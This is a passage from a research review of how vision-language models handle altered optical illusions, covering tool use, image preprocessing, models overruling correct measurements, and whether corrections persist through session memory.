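A program that measures the circles correctly helps only if the model runs it. In 2025, Vo and colleagues gave OpenAI's o4-mini a Python tool, which it used for only about 7% of the questions about illusions.

### o4-mini with Python

The experiment compared o4-mini without tools, accessed through OpenAI's API, with o4-mini in ChatGPT, where it could run Python to crop, enlarge or analyse an image. Vo and colleagues used only the largest version of each image because ChatGPT limits the number of questions. They counted the tool calls in the record that OpenAI lets users export.

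The table covers all seven tasks, with figures in per cent. The patterned grids are rows of dots or tally marks in which one cell breaks the pattern.

| Task | Correct without tools | Correct with tools available | Questions on which it used them | Correct when it used them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 0.0 | 3.3 | 39.6 | 8.3 |
| Logos | 13.2 | 15.6 | 10.9 | 68.8 |
| Flags | 18.8 | 21.6 | 38.8 | 60.0 |
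| Chess pieces | 53.1 | 51.0 | 37.5 | 75.0 |
| Game boards | 5.4 | 14.1 | 26.8 | 53.3 |
| Optical illusions | 50.4 | 52.1 | 6.8 | 76.5 |
| Patterned grids | 21.4 | 17.9 | 47.3 | 19.2 |
| Mean | 23.2 | 25.1 | 29.7 | 51.6 |

Access to tools raised the mean by 1.9 points. The paper also gives a gain of 4.83 points, but that figure compares the ChatGPT result with o4-mini's score on all three image sizes. In another of the paper's tests, asking models to double-check their answers added 2.7 points without any tools.

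The gain on illusions was small because o4-mini rarely used the tool. If a model uses tools on a share *u* of the questions, and gets a share *a* right with them and *b* without them, its overall accuracy is *u* × *a* + (1 − *u*) × *b*. With *u* = 6.8%, *a* = 76.5% and an overall accuracy of 52.1%, *b* is about 50.3%. So o4-mini was at chance when it answered directly, and its few uses of Python raised its overall accuracy by less than two percentage points.

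o4-mini would not necessarily have scored 76% if it had always run code. The 6.8% is about 18 of 264 questions, and 76.5% fits 13 right answers out of 17. Someone guessing "yes" or "no" would get at least 13 of 17 right about 2.5% of the time, so the result is probably not luck, but it is imprecise. The model also chose when to use the tool, perhaps on easier pictures. The tables combine original and altered images, and they don't show whether the code measured anything or only enlarged the picture.

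On other tasks, o4-mini often used tools and still failed. It ran code for 40% of the animal questions and got 8% of those right. The fifth leg in a picture of a puma can't be found with a colour rule like the one that separates an orange circle from grey rings.

### Possible reasons for not using the tool

Vo and colleagues attribute the low tool use to overconfidence. They think strong prior beliefs lead a model to answer at once, without recognising that it needs to examine the picture. In a separate test, o4-mini reported an average confidence of 85% while answering about 20% of the questions correctly. It also spent an average of 2.3 seconds on each illusion question, compared with 5 to 17 seconds on the other tasks.

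If prior beliefs suppress tool use, o4-mini should have used tools least on the most familiar subjects, but the evidence for this is mixed. The model used tools most on the patterned grids, which Vo and colleagues invented for the study, and rarely on logos and illusions. But Vo and colleagues rank animals as the most familiar subject, and o4-mini used tools on 40% of the animal questions. Its low tool use on illusions may also have another explanation, because they were the only task with yes-or-no questions, which may have appeared simple enough to answer without code.

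Training that rewards only correct answers could also teach a model to avoid tools. *ToolVision* (2026) describes each tool call as a liability for a model that isn't specifically rewarded for using tools, because the code may fail to run or the model may misread the result. But *Act Wisely* (2026) reports the opposite problem in many open models, which call tools even when they could answer directly. Vision-language models therefore do not consistently underuse tools.

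### Models that point at what they count

Some models can point at objects by giving the coordinates of each one, and counting the coordinates gives the number of objects. Vo and colleagues tested three such models, Moondream-2B, Molmo-7B-D and Molmo-72B. The three models averaged 36% over the seven tasks, about twice the 17% of the five main models, although Moondream-2B is much smaller than those five.

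Pointing was optional for the two Molmo models, and the wording of the question greatly affected both how often they pointed and how accurate they were. When asked questions like "How many legs does this animal have?", they pointed 39% of the time and got 29% right. When told to count the legs, they pointed 63% of the time and got 45% right. The same change of wording raised the average accuracy of the five main models by only about one percentage point.

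Vo and colleagues suggest overconfidence as an explanation here too, but they also note that the Molmo models learned to point in response to certain phrases. "Count" may be one of those phrases. Under either explanation, users get better results by explicitly asking for the operation than by asking a question that merely requires it.

Pointing worked best on animals, where Molmo-7B-D's accuracy was 83% when it pointed and 46% overall, and Molmo-72B's was 90% when it pointed and 49% overall. Pointing could also reduce accuracy. On chess pieces, Molmo-7B-D got 8% right when it pointed and 24% overall.

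None of this carried over to the illusions. A point in the middle of a circle shows where the circle is but not how wide it is. A model could mark the left and right edges of each circle and compare the distances, but its marks would have to be accurate to within a few pixels.

### Numbers, changed pictures and prepared pictures

Software can help a model with the orange circles in different ways, which leave different amounts of work to the model.

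| Kind of help | Example | What the model still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Code that returns numbers | a program reports widths of 100 and 90 pixels | decide to run it, check that it measured the circles, compare two numbers |
| A tool that returns a changed picture | a crop shows the two circles side by side | decide to use it, then judge the sizes by eye |
| Preprocessing chosen in advance | a developer's software erases the rings before the model sees the picture | judge the sizes by eye |

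When a tool returns a number, the model does not have to judge a second picture. An edited picture passes through the same image encoder as the original, so the model can misjudge it too. The competition entry by Wang and Wang gives the model tools that edit the picture by drawing lines, cropping regions and placing them side by side.

*Don't Show Pixels, Show Cues* (2026) gives a reason to prefer text. It converts the output of vision tools, such as estimates of depth or motion, into short structured descriptions. It concludes that when the tools already supply the needed information, the form of their output is a bigger limit on models than the number of tool calls or model size.

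*The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that models can ignore changed pictures. The researchers tested six open models that can crop and enlarge parts of an image, on five benchmarks that mostly require finding small details. Using the tool changed accuracy by −3.7 to +21.3 points, depending on the model and benchmark.

The researchers then secretly replaced every crop the model requested with a random part of the same picture. This changed the accuracy of DeepEyes and Thyme by at most 1.6 points. Thyme, which writes code to crop its images, had scored 2.6 to 6.3 points higher with the tool than without it, so its improvement can't have depended much on what the crops showed. Two Qwen3-VL models and Mini-o3 lost between 15 and 64 points, partly because they noticed the wrong crops and kept asking for new ones until they reached the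 limit.

On one benchmark, Wang and colleagues also estimated that a crop contributed to the answer and the model stopped at a sensible point in 8% of DeepEyes's attempts and 45% of Mini-o3's. Most of the gain from tools came from those attempts. A count of tool calls can therefore overstate how often tools affect answers. The study covers only cropping, though, and a model might treat a width printed by code differently from an enlarged picture.

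### Code on images in commercial products

Vo and colleagues tested o4-mini in ChatGPT, a product OpenAI had promoted for its visual reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (2025), o3 and o4-mini could crop, enlarge and rotate a user's pictures while reasoning. OpenAI reports 95.7% accuracy on V*, a test of finding small details in large images, but acknowledges that the models could misread a picture and answer wrongly even after making the right tool calls. Neither model is still available in ChatGPT.

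A model can score high on V* and still rarely use its tools on illusions. It has an obvious reason to zoom in on a tiny sign in a street scene, but two large orange circles are easy to see and don't appear to need processing.

Google released a similar feature in January 2026. The model plans a step, writes Python to change or analyse the image, and inspects the result before it answers (Doshi, 2026, *Introducing Agentic Vision in Gemini 3 Flash*). Google claims that this improves quality by 5–10% on most vision benchmarks. The model decided on its own when to enlarge small details, but had to be asked explicitly to rotate an image or do "visual math". Measuring two circles is closer to calculation than to zooming, so users of that version would probably have had to ask for it. Google planned to make these steps automatic, and has released several newer models since.

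*OpenVLHarness* (2026) gives some indication of which tools the latest models choose. It offers GPT-6 Astra and four other models a choice of tools for a range of visual tasks. All five most often used a tool that locates objects, which accounted for 45% to 63% of their calls. Python coding made up a small share, mainly in spatial reasoning tasks. These models had specialised alternatives to code, so the figures don't show how often they would write a measuring program if Python were their only tool.

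### Independent tests of models that write code

In *TIR-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of tasks that call for image processing, o3 with a code interpreter had the highest average accuracy, at 46%. The best model without tools, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was only 15% above random guessing. These are different models, so a fairer comparison is between GPT-4.1 alone and GPT-4.1 with PyVision, a system that lets it write code to process images. GPT-4.1 scored 13% higher with PyVision.

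*VTC-Bench* (2026) finds that models that call tools more often also solve more tasks, although this could be because more capable models do both. On some pictures, current models do use the first steps of the program for measuring circles, since selecting a range of colours and grouping connected pixels are among the tools they call most often.

*An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gains. Its benchmark has 85 questions that require people to look back and forth across a realistic picture, for instance to trace a rope or find matching shapes. The researchers tested three models both without tools and as coding agents that could write and run programs on each image.

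| Model | Correct without tools | Correct as a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 10.6% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.4% | 24.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.5% | 50.6% |

Three people averaged 96.1% without tools. The agents did best on comparisons of shape, pattern and similar properties, getting 43% to 66% correct, because a program can crop the regions and measure them. They did worst on tracing paths, and none counted a set of tangled loops correctly. Comparing the widths of two circles is also a task that suits code.

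The agents also used their tools heavily, averaging 34 to 53 calls per question. o4-mini's low rate of tool use therefore doesn't predict how often newer models will use tools in a coding environment. But none of these pictures resembles a famous illusion, so the result doesn't show whether a model that recognises the Ebbinghaus figure would still write a program.

Without tools, the models made errors like those they made on altered illusions. In two tasks that asked which parts of a pair of pictures differed, they missed 73% to 100% of the real differences and reported false ones much less often. Zhang and colleagues think the models default to "same" when they can't resolve a comparison. This supports Shinozaki and colleagues' suggestion that models tend to call similar shapes the same, even when they have no textbook answer to recall.

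Code introduced errors of its own. In one picture, a program treated the cracks between cobblestones as the lines it was meant to analyse, and the agent counted 12 enclosed areas instead of 10. In another, the program treated a shadowed hedge as an open path. The agents didn't notice these mistakes, even though they had produced images that showed them. A clean drawing of orange circles is much less likely to cause such errors than a photograph of that drawing.

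### Preprocessing chosen in advance

Researchers have obtained larger gains by changing the picture before the model sees it than by giving the model tools. In the benchmark of Vo and colleagues, removing the background around the objects raised o4-mini's average accuracy from 20.3% to 32.5%, a gain of about 12 points, while giving it Python added 1.9 points. Across all five main models, average accuracy rose from 17.1% to 38.1% when the background was removed.

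The entry by Zha and colleagues to the DataCV 2026 challenge shows how far this approach can go on altered illusions. It finished second, 0.47% behind the winner. A word in the question, such as "size" or "parallel", determines what the software does to the picture, so the model never has to recognise that it needs help. Zha and colleagues report the following scores as they added parts to the system:

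| Version | Sample of 63 pictures | Official test of 630 pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Simple preprocessing and a simple prompt | 77.77% | 56.67% |
| plus a grey background to isolate the targets | 81.0% | not reported |
| plus highlighting of the targets | 84.12% | not reported |
| plus reference lines | 87.30% | 73.10% |
| plus new prompts and a vote over five answers | 98.41% | 90.48% |

On the sample, the scores correspond to 49, 51, 53, 55 and 62 correct answers. Each of the three middle steps added only two correct answers, too few to show that any one of them helped. On the official test, which is more informative, better preprocessing added 16 points and the last step added another 17.

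Voting probably accounts for less than half of that last gain. In a separate test on the sample, a vote over five answers scored 3.4 points higher than a single answer, while the whole step gained 11.1 points. Much of the rest may come from the prompts, but a change of model may also have contributed. The team switched from the open model GLM-4.6V to Claude Opus 4.6 during development, and their table doesn't list the model used for each row.

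General image enhancement helped much less than operations specific to each illusion, such as overlaying the two Ebbinghaus circles. With sharpening and stronger contrast, Claude scored 74.51% on the sample. For the Müller-Lyer lines, preprocessing brought no significant gain, and the final system uses only the prompt.

Zha and colleagues asked three models to propose ways of weakening each illusion, and about 60% of the final methods came from those proposals. Claude, for example, suggested the overlay for comparing sizes. A model can therefore propose a good method and still not apply it unprompted when someone asks about a picture.

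*Spatial Colour Mixing Illusions as a Perception Stress Test for Vision-Language Models* (Basoc, Cosma and Radoi, 2026) studied a different kind of illusion, made by covering ordinary photographs of animals with coloured stripes or grids. The 61 people tested were substantially better than the nine open models at recognising the animals.

People often recognise such a picture more easily from a distance or by squinting. To imitate this, the researchers blurred each picture, or shrank it and enlarged it again. This recovered part of the accuracy that Google's Gemma 3 12B had lost on two of the three patterns. Shrinking by a factor of eight gave the largest improvement, more than 30% at one strength of distortion. Accuracy barely changed on the third pattern, which consisted of red, green and blue stripes.

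Basoc and colleagues then tested whether GPT-5 mini would find a remedy on its own. They used one of the patterns where blurring had helped Gemma, and ran the model without code, with code optional and with code required. Its accuracy didn't improve in either condition with code. They conclude that the model doesn't detect when its perception is unreliable. That could explain the result when code was optional, but not when it was required. In that case, the code may not have included a helpful operation, or the blurring that helped Gemma may not help GPT-5 mini.

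### The missing experiment on altered illusions

No published study appears to compare the same model on altered illusions with and without code that measures the targets. The ChatGPT test used altered illusions, but o4-mini rarely ran code, and its programs may not have measured anything. The coding agents took many measurements, but on unfamiliar pictures. The challenge entry did well on altered illusions, but its software changed the pictures, and the model still made the final judgement by looking at them.

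Given these results, a program that finds the circles correctly would probably improve accuracy on altered Ebbinghaus figures, since code helps most with this kind of comparison. The results don't show how large the improvement would be, or how often a current model would write such a program without being asked.

An experiment could test whether a model uses its tools, and how much accuracy they add, by showing it equal numbers of original and altered images under four conditions: without code, with code available, with code and an instruction to measure the targets, and with the correct widths in the prompt. If accuracy rises with the instruction, the model was underusing its tool. If it rises again when the prompt supplies the widths, some of the model's programs were faulty or it misread their output. Any remaining errors occur even though the model has the correct widths.

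## Correct measurements that the model overrules

A model can have evidence that settles a question and still give an answer that contradicts it. Wang and Wang saw this in their entry to the DataCV 2026 challenge, in which a Gemini Flash model marked up and cropped pictures of illusions before answering.

### A loop of drawing, cropping and comparing

The model starts with the picture, its width and height in pixels, and the question. In each round it looks at the images it has so far, calls one or more tools, and gets the results back as new images. For classic illusions, the tools draw a line, rectangle or circle, crop a region, or put two crops side by side. The model can answer after any round and has at most ten rounds.

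Each tool call copies the image, draws on or crops the copy, and stores it under a new number, leaving the existing image unchanged. For the orange circles, the model could crop each circle, put the crops side by side, and go back to the original if a crop had cut off an edge.

The instructions tell the model to sort the question into one of seven categories, such as size comparison or line straightness, and they recommend a sequence of tools for each. Wang and Wang checked the logs and found that the model largely followed these recommendations.

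None of these tools returns a width, because Wang and Wang thought the rules for the challenge's first task, on classic illusions, forbade pipelines that decide by measurement. The public rules of the DataCV Workshop (2026) prohibit training and allow prompts, tools and agents, but include nothing about measurement. Zha and colleagues interpreted the rules much as Wang and Wang did, and stress that the model always makes the final judgement in their entry.

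The visual aid for the Poggendorff figure was close to a measurement. The software of Zha and colleagues fitted a straight line to the red pixels of one segment and drew its extension across the rectangle. It could also have calculated how far the extension missed the other segment, but the model had to judge that gap by eye.

Wang and Wang's entry to this task therefore tests visual aids. It doesn't show what a model does with a program's measurement that one circle is 100 pixels wide and the other 90.

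### The challenge scores

Wang and Wang give no accuracy figures, but *Beyond Shortcuts* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes a ranking of nine teams. The top score is listed under a team name, but it is presumably Wang and Wang's because they won the first task. Guo and colleagues came second using only instructions, which told the model not to estimate lengths or angles, to separate the targets from the background, and to question its first judgement.

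The table gives these scores in per cent, with those that Zha and colleagues report for themselves.

| Entry | Altered | Originals | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Wang (presumably) | 61.90 | 81.43 | 71.67 |
| Guo and colleagues | 67.62 | 70.48 | 69.05 |
| Zha and colleagues | 82.38 | 98.57 | 90.48 |

The last row conflicts with the ranking, in which no team scored above 71.67%. Different pictures probably don't explain the conflict, since the altered-image scores in both papers match whole numbers of correct answers out of 210. The 90.48% score may come from a separate submission, but Zha and colleagues' claim of second place is doubtful.

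The textbook answer to every question in this task was "yes". If the top score belongs to Wang and Wang, their system said "yes" to about 81% of the originals and 38% of the altered images, so its answers depended on the targets. Its 62% accuracy on altered images is higher than the below-chance results without tools, but how much drawing and cropping contributed is unknown, because the results without tools come from the validation images and the instructions changed along with the tools.

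### A straight line beside a curved one

In the Hering illusion, straight lines look bowed because they cross a fan of radiating lines. In an altered version, the lines really curve. Wang and Wang instruct the model to draw a straight horizontal line at the same height as the target line, then crop the region that contains both.

The model nearly always drew its line in a suitable place, and the target clearly curved away from the line. Yet the model often reported that the target was straight. Wang and Wang conclude that the model's belief about Hering figures overrode the visual evidence.

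That is plausible, but the model may not have detected the curve. It needs only the target's height to place the reference line, and it can estimate that without detecting a bend. The image encoder may then lose a slight curve in the crop. *Seeing but Not Believing* finds that vision-language models often attend to the region with the relevant evidence even when they answer wrongly, but attention to a region doesn't prove that the model detected the shape of a line in it.

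The reference line may have encouraged the error. When Sun and colleagues drew guide lines over illusions, most models moved towards the textbook answer. A tendency to answer "yes" would also produce "straight" here, and the task has no opposite question to test for this.

In Wang and Wang's example, the model either overruled a picture or failed to see what the picture showed. Numbers would make the case clearer. If a program reported that the target lies 0 pixels from the reference line at both ends and 6 pixels from it in the middle, a model that read those numbers and still answered "straight" would be overruling a measurement.

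### Two greys one step apart

The model did receive measurements in the challenge's second task, which has multiple-choice questions about real-world illusions and anomalies. One of the extra tools for this task returns the colour at a chosen point as a hex code, which gives the amounts of red, green and blue as two-digit numbers in base 16. In one example, the tool returned #8F8F8F and #909090. The model noted that the codes differed, then called the colours "effectively the same".

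The two codes differ in every digit, but the colours are nearly identical. In decimal, 8F is 8 × 16 + 15 = 143 and 90 is 9 × 16 + 0 = 144, so each colour channel differs by one step on a scale from 0 to 255, or about 0.4% of the range.

Wang and Wang treat this as another case where the model fails to draw the right conclusion from its own evidence. But their instructions set no tolerance, so the model had to choose one. "Effectively the same" is a sensible answer if the question is about differences people could notice, and it is wrong only if the question is whether the stored values are identical. Wang and Wang also suggest telling the model to ignore differences below a certain number of steps. If that rule allowed a difference of one step, following it would produce the answer they criticise.

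The model chose its tolerance after seeing the numbers, so it could use the same phrase to dismiss a difference of 10 steps. To test whether the famous illusion influences the tolerance, an experimenter could show the model the same two color codes as paint samples, without the illusion. If the model called a gap of 10 steps "different" for paint but "the same" for an illusion, its memory of the illusion would be the likely cause.

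Compression can cause the opposite mistake. According to Wang and Wang, JPEG compression can shift a region's average colour by several steps, so two patches drawn in the same colour can have different colour codes when measured. The model may then accept the difference as real and report that a genuine illusion isn't one. For example, if both patches had a value of 143 but measure 141 and 145 after compression, they count as different with a tolerance of zero and the same with a tolerance of five.

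Compression can also cause errors in questions about edges, because it can leave a thin grey fringe where two colours meet, which the model may mistake for a drawn boundary. A tolerance for patch colours would not prevent this error, because the program or the model also has to decide how wide or dark a fringe must be to count as a line.

All these observations come from Wang and Wang's reading of the model's transcripts. They say "often" and "sometimes" but don't count the cases, so their work shows that these errors occur but not how common they are. Zha and colleagues come closer to giving a rate for their own system, attributing 2–3% to "residual knowledge override" on famous illusions, but they don't explain how they identified an override. They describe a neighbouring figure as a share of errors, but their three categories add up to only 9–14%, a range that includes the system's overall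 error rate of 9.52%, so the figures look more like shares of all pictures.

### Ignoring correct results and accepting wrong ones

Mathematics gives better counts of how often models overrule correct results, because the tool returns a number and the right answer is known. In *When to Trust Tools?*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) studied open models that write and run Python while solving problems. In one example, the model reached 18 by reasoning, and it still answered 18 after its code returned the correct answer, 17.

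Xu and colleagues used a language model to review more than 32,000 solutions. In 40% to 60% of the wrong ones, the solver's reasoning conflicted with its code's output, and in over half of these conflicts the solver followed its reasoning. Across four models and four sets of problems, ignoring a correct result accounted for at least 15% of the errors every time. These models overruled correct results without being shown a famous illusion.

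Their remedy is a rule for when to trust the code. It takes the probability *p* of the model's most likely choice at each of the *n* pieces of text in the program, and combines them into a confidence score:

*C* = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *pₙ*)^(1/*n*)

If *C* reaches a threshold, the system inserts an instruction to accept the result. Otherwise, it tells the model to reconsider its reasoning and code. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose by 4.1 to 7.5 points, depending on the model. The rule would need testing before being used on images, because *C* measures the model's confidence in what it wrote. A program could score high even if the model typed in two equal radii instead of measuring them.

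Help Net Security's *An AI CAPTCHA solver talked itself out of the right answer* describes tests at Bern University of Applied Sciences in which Gemini 3.1 Pro overruled a script that was right, while GPT-4o and Grok accepted the script's answers.

Always accepting a tool's result is not a solution, because the tool can be wrong. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) tested seven models on 871 arithmetic word problems with a code tool that scaled its results up or down. When the models used the tool, they adopted its wrong result 21.5% of the time on average, ranging from 1.7% for Gemma-4-12B to 36.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The average was almost the same, 21.4%, on problems that a model had solved correctly without the tool.

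Tools that analyse images can mislead a model in the same way. In *ToolGate*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) examined 15,782 calls by a Qwen3-VL model to tools such as text recognition and object detection, and asked the model for its answer before and after each call. The answer changed from wrong to right in 11.8% of cases and from right to wrong in 9.9%. In a smaller sample, the model switched to a wrong answer in 43 of the 309 cases (13.9%) where it had been right and the tool was wrong. Liu and colleagues call this a rough estimate because two automatic reviews of the sample often disagreed.

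They also ran a controlled test with objects known to be in the picture. When a line of text falsely reported that the detector had found nothing, the model's average probability of answering that the object was visible was 0.142, versus 0.993 when the text reported a detection. Instructing the model to distrust tools that contradict the picture raised the lower figure only to 0.461. A written result can therefore override the visual evidence, which helps if the program measured a width correctly and hurts if it measured the wrong pixels.

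### Who states the verdict

A developer can have the program print two widths and leave the comparison to the model, or have it apply the tolerance and print the verdict as well. For the orange circles, the full output might be:

```
objects found: 2
left: 100 px    right: 90 px
difference: 10% of the larger    tolerance: 2%
verdict: left is larger
```

If the program prints the verdict, the same widths always produce the same verdict, whatever illusion the picture resembles. The tolerance is visible, and the model can't widen it to match the textbook answer. The model can still contradict the printed verdict, but a user who sees the output will notice.

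The main argument for letting the model decide is that the program may be wrong. It may have measured the fins of a Müller-Lyer figure along with the shafts, or counted part of a caption as a circle. A model that sees the picture might catch such a mistake, but if the program prints only "left is larger", the model lacks the information needed to find it.

A short calculation shows how good the model's checking has to be. Let *q* be the share of pictures on which the program's verdict is right. The model overrules a share *r* of the right verdicts and a share *s* of the wrong ones. If there are only two possible answers, overruling a wrong verdict gives the right one, so the final accuracy is:

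*q* × (1 − *r*) + (1 − *q*) × *s*

Overruling the program raises accuracy only if (1 − *q*) × *s* is greater than *q* × *r*, where *q* is the share of the program's verdicts that are right, *r* is the share of right verdicts the model overrules, and *s* is the share of wrong verdicts it corrects. If the program is right 95% of the time, *s* has to be more than 19 times *r*, so a model that overrules 3% of the right verdicts must correct more than 57% of the wrong ones. If the program is right only 60% of the time, perhaps because it is measuring photographs taken at an angle, the same model needs to correct only more than 4.5%.

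The model's memory also affects which results it doubts. On a genuine Müller-Lyer figure, memory could help the model catch an error, because the lines are known to be equal and a program that includes the fins reports very different lengths. Altered figures are the ones that the user needs measured, but on an altered Ebbinghaus figure, memory would lead the model to doubt a correct report of 100 and 90 pixels and accept a false report of two equal widths.

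For clean drawings, it is therefore better to let the program apply the tolerance and give the verdict. The model can still check whether the program measured the right objects, for instance by viewing a copy of the picture with the measured regions outlined. If it finds a fault, it should describe it and have the program measure again rather than substitute its own estimate of the sizes. This division suits Wang and Wang's observation that their model was good at locating a line but poor at drawing a conclusion from it. But the coding agents that Zhang and colleagues tested overlooked errors in images they had produced, so automatic checks, such as counting objects, should not depend on the model.

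If the model has to state the verdict, asking for the comparison separately may help. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) gave models engineering problems with loads or speeds that a beam or disk could not withstand. In one format that required a full answer, Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted 6 of 20 impossible loads. When asked only whether the beam could carry the load, it rejected all six of those loads. A developer could similarly give the model the two widths and the tolerance, without the picture or the name of the illusion, and ask only whether the difference exceeds the tolerance.

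## Whether a correction lasts into the next session

A user shows a model the drawing with orange circles of 100 and 90 pixels, and the model calls them equal. When the user asks it to check, it runs a program and replies, "I measured; the left circle is larger." The next day the user shows it another drawing of the same kind. Whether the correction still helps depends on where it is stored.

| Where the next question comes | What carries the correction | What would lose it |
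|---|---|---|
| Later in the same session | the measurement and the picture, which the model can still read | a new picture, pressure from the user, or the removal of early messages from a long session |
| New session without saved memory | nothing | the end of the first session |
| New session with saved memory | a note from the first session | a service that does not save or retrieve the note, or a model that ignores it |
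| Any session with a further-trained model | the changed weights | a switch to another model, later training, or a figure unlike the training pictures |

No published study appears to have tested whether a model's corrected answer about an illusion lasts into a new session. The closest evidence comes from other visual tasks and from one user's chats with Claude, so we can only deduce much of what happens with circles.

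### Later turns of the same session

Within the same session, the model can reread the two widths, so it can answer a second question about the same drawing without measuring again. A different drawing needs new measurements, because the widths of 100 and 90 pixels don't apply to its circles. For the new drawing, the earlier exchange is only an example of a picture in which the textbook answer was wrong.

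Mishra (2024), in *When Truth Doesn't Matter*, describes a November 2024 chat with Claude. Shown an altered Ebbinghaus figure with a larger right circle, Claude called the circles equal. Shown two plain circles of different sizes, it correctly said that the right one was clearly larger. When Mishra uploaded the altered figure again, Claude again called the circles equal. Its correct comparison of the plain circles did not carry over to the altered figure a few messages later. The chat doesn't show a correction failing, because nobody had told Claude that its first answer was wrong.

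Claude came closer to correcting itself on Mishra's two Ponzo figures. Both had lines of unequal length, but Claude called the lines equal each time. When asked whether it was sure about the second figure, it replied that the bottom line was physically longer, "unlike the previous examples where they were equal in length". The lines in the previous examples had also been unequal, so Claude corrected only its answer about the second figure.

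A challenge from the user also gives the model no evidence. Mishra showed Claude two triangular figures side by side, one of which could exist as a solid object. Claude first called both impossible. When told that one was possible, it chose the one on the right, then the left, then the right again, then said it was unsure, and finally chose the left. Mishra's messages contained no new information about the figures. In TechRadar's *If ChatGPT can be fooled by this simple optical illusion*, by contrast, ChatGPT kept its wrong answer when given the chance to change it. A printed measurement would give both the model and the user a fixed result to refer back to, but Claude ran no code in Mishra's chats, so they don't show whether a model would keep a measured answer when challenged.

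Controlled experiments show that examples earlier in a session can help models answer correctly. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, gave models up to 32 pictures with correct answers before asking about a new one. The tasks were counting an animal's legs, naming colours and shapes, and judging directions and spatial relations. Some pictures were ordinary, and others, such as one of a peacock with three legs, were altered so that the usual answer was wrong. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when two Qwen3-VL models saw 16 examples instead of none.

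| Model | Altered, all tasks | Ordinary, all tasks | Altered, counting | Ordinary, counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | +15.1 | −1.6 | +32.6 | −7.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | +27.2 | +2.9 | +29.4 | −6.3 |

Accuracy rose mainly on the altered pictures, where the models had to stop relying on the usual answer. This suggests the examples taught more than how to format an answer, which should have helped about equally on both kinds of picture. Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters gained less, and shuffling the answers in the examples made little difference to small models, so small models seem to have barely used the examples' content.

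With 16 examples, the models also paid less attention to image regions that suggested the animal's identity and more to regions that showed its legs. Blocking the identity regions had a similar effect without any examples, raising Gemma-4 31B's accuracy on the counting task from 40.9% to 58.8%.

Wang and colleagues balanced the answers in their examples and, where possible, mixed ordinary and altered pictures. A single correction, such as "I measured; the left circle is larger", gives the model only one answer, and the model could take it to mean that all such pictures contain unequal circles. It would then make the same error as GPT-5, which called equal targets different when told to set its knowledge aside. A user who wants the correction to last through a session could therefore have the model also measure a genuine Ebbinghaus figure, in which the circles are equal.

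Examples also can't replace a missing ability. When models counted 8 to 16 simple shapes that didn't resemble anything famous, examples had uneven effects, and for some counts, including 10 and 15, accuracy was lower with examples than without them. This suggests that examples should help a model like GPT-5 more than Qwen2.5-VL-72B. In altered Ebbinghaus pictures without rings, GPT-5 detected the difference 83% of the time, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B detected it 16% of the time.

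### A new session without saved memory

If the service passes nothing from one session to the next and has not replaced the model, the measurement is lost when the session ends. The next session starts from the same weights and contains only the new picture and question, so the expected error rate is the same as before the correction. This follows from how the models work and needs no experiment.

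Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about language models, calls it a common misconception that an AI remembers what people have told it in the past. But he also reports that ChatGPT's memory expanded in 2025. Besides saved memories, paying users got a feature that draws on their chat history, and a newer memory feature began to reach free users on 3 June. A new chat can therefore carry over information from earlier ones, so anyone testing whether a correction has disappeared has to switch these features off first.

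A model whose error rate hasn't changed after a correction can still answer correctly in the next session. The five main models that Vo and colleagues tested got an average of 24% of their questions about altered illusions right without being corrected. If a user corrects such a model and then gets the right answer in a new session, that would have happened about one time in four anyway. Two right answers in a row would still happen about 6% of the time if the answers were independent, so it takes many pictures to tell a lasting correction from luck.

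### A new session with saved memory

A service carries memory into a new session by saving information, retrieving it when it is relevant, and giving it to the model, which then has to act on it. *Seeing, Maintaining, and Learning* (2026), a survey of memory in systems that handle images, notes that the form in which a system stores an experience limits what it can recover later. If a service saves the sentence "the left circle was larger" but not the picture, nobody can repeat the measurement or find out that it included part of a caption.

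*Agentic Learner with Grow-and-Refine Multimodal Semantic Memory* (Bo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains the closest test of saved lessons. Its system, ViLoMem, works through a benchmark one question at a time.

1. The model answers, and a checker compares its answer with the correct one.
2. If the answer is wrong, other models write a short guideline on what to look at or how to reason.
3. The system stores a visual guideline together with its picture, and merges it with any existing guideline that is nearly the same.
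4. For a new question, it finds stored pictures that look similar, then keeps the guidelines whose text suits the question.

One of the six benchmarks was HallusionBench, Guan and colleagues' collection of original and edited pictures. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Both columns show results with step-by-step reasoning, so the difference between them is the best estimate of the lessons' effect on accuracy.

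| Model and source of the lessons | Without lessons | With lessons | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, same benchmark | 74.44 | 75.29 | +0.85 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, same benchmark | 74.58 | 75.21 | +0.63 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, same benchmark | 73.08 | 73.19 | +0.11 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, the other five benchmarks | 73.08 | 70.66 | −2.42 |

If every question counts equally, GPT-4.1 gained about 10 correct answers out of 1,129 questions, and the smaller Qwen model gained about one. Only 144 of the questions involve illusions, so the whole gain could have come from maps or charts. GPT-4.1 with the lessons scored 17 points above its published 58.50%, but nearly all of that difference was present without the lessons, so comparing against the published score would greatly overstate how much they helped.

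Even these small gains came when the checker had the correct answers, which a user asking about an unfamiliar picture usually doesn't have. Measuring with code could supply them, since a reliable program computes the correct answer from the picture itself.

Saved lessons helped more with mathematics. They raised GPT-4.1's score by 6.48 points on MathVision, a set of mathematical problems with pictures. In another experiment, lessons from four mathematics benchmarks raised accuracy on a fifth from 72.53% to 74.58% as the collection grew from about 100 to 3,000 samples. The final accuracy was slightly higher than with lessons from the fifth benchmark itself. Lessons can thus carry over between similar tasks, but the loss of 2.42 points on HallusionBench suggests that irrelevant ones can do harm.

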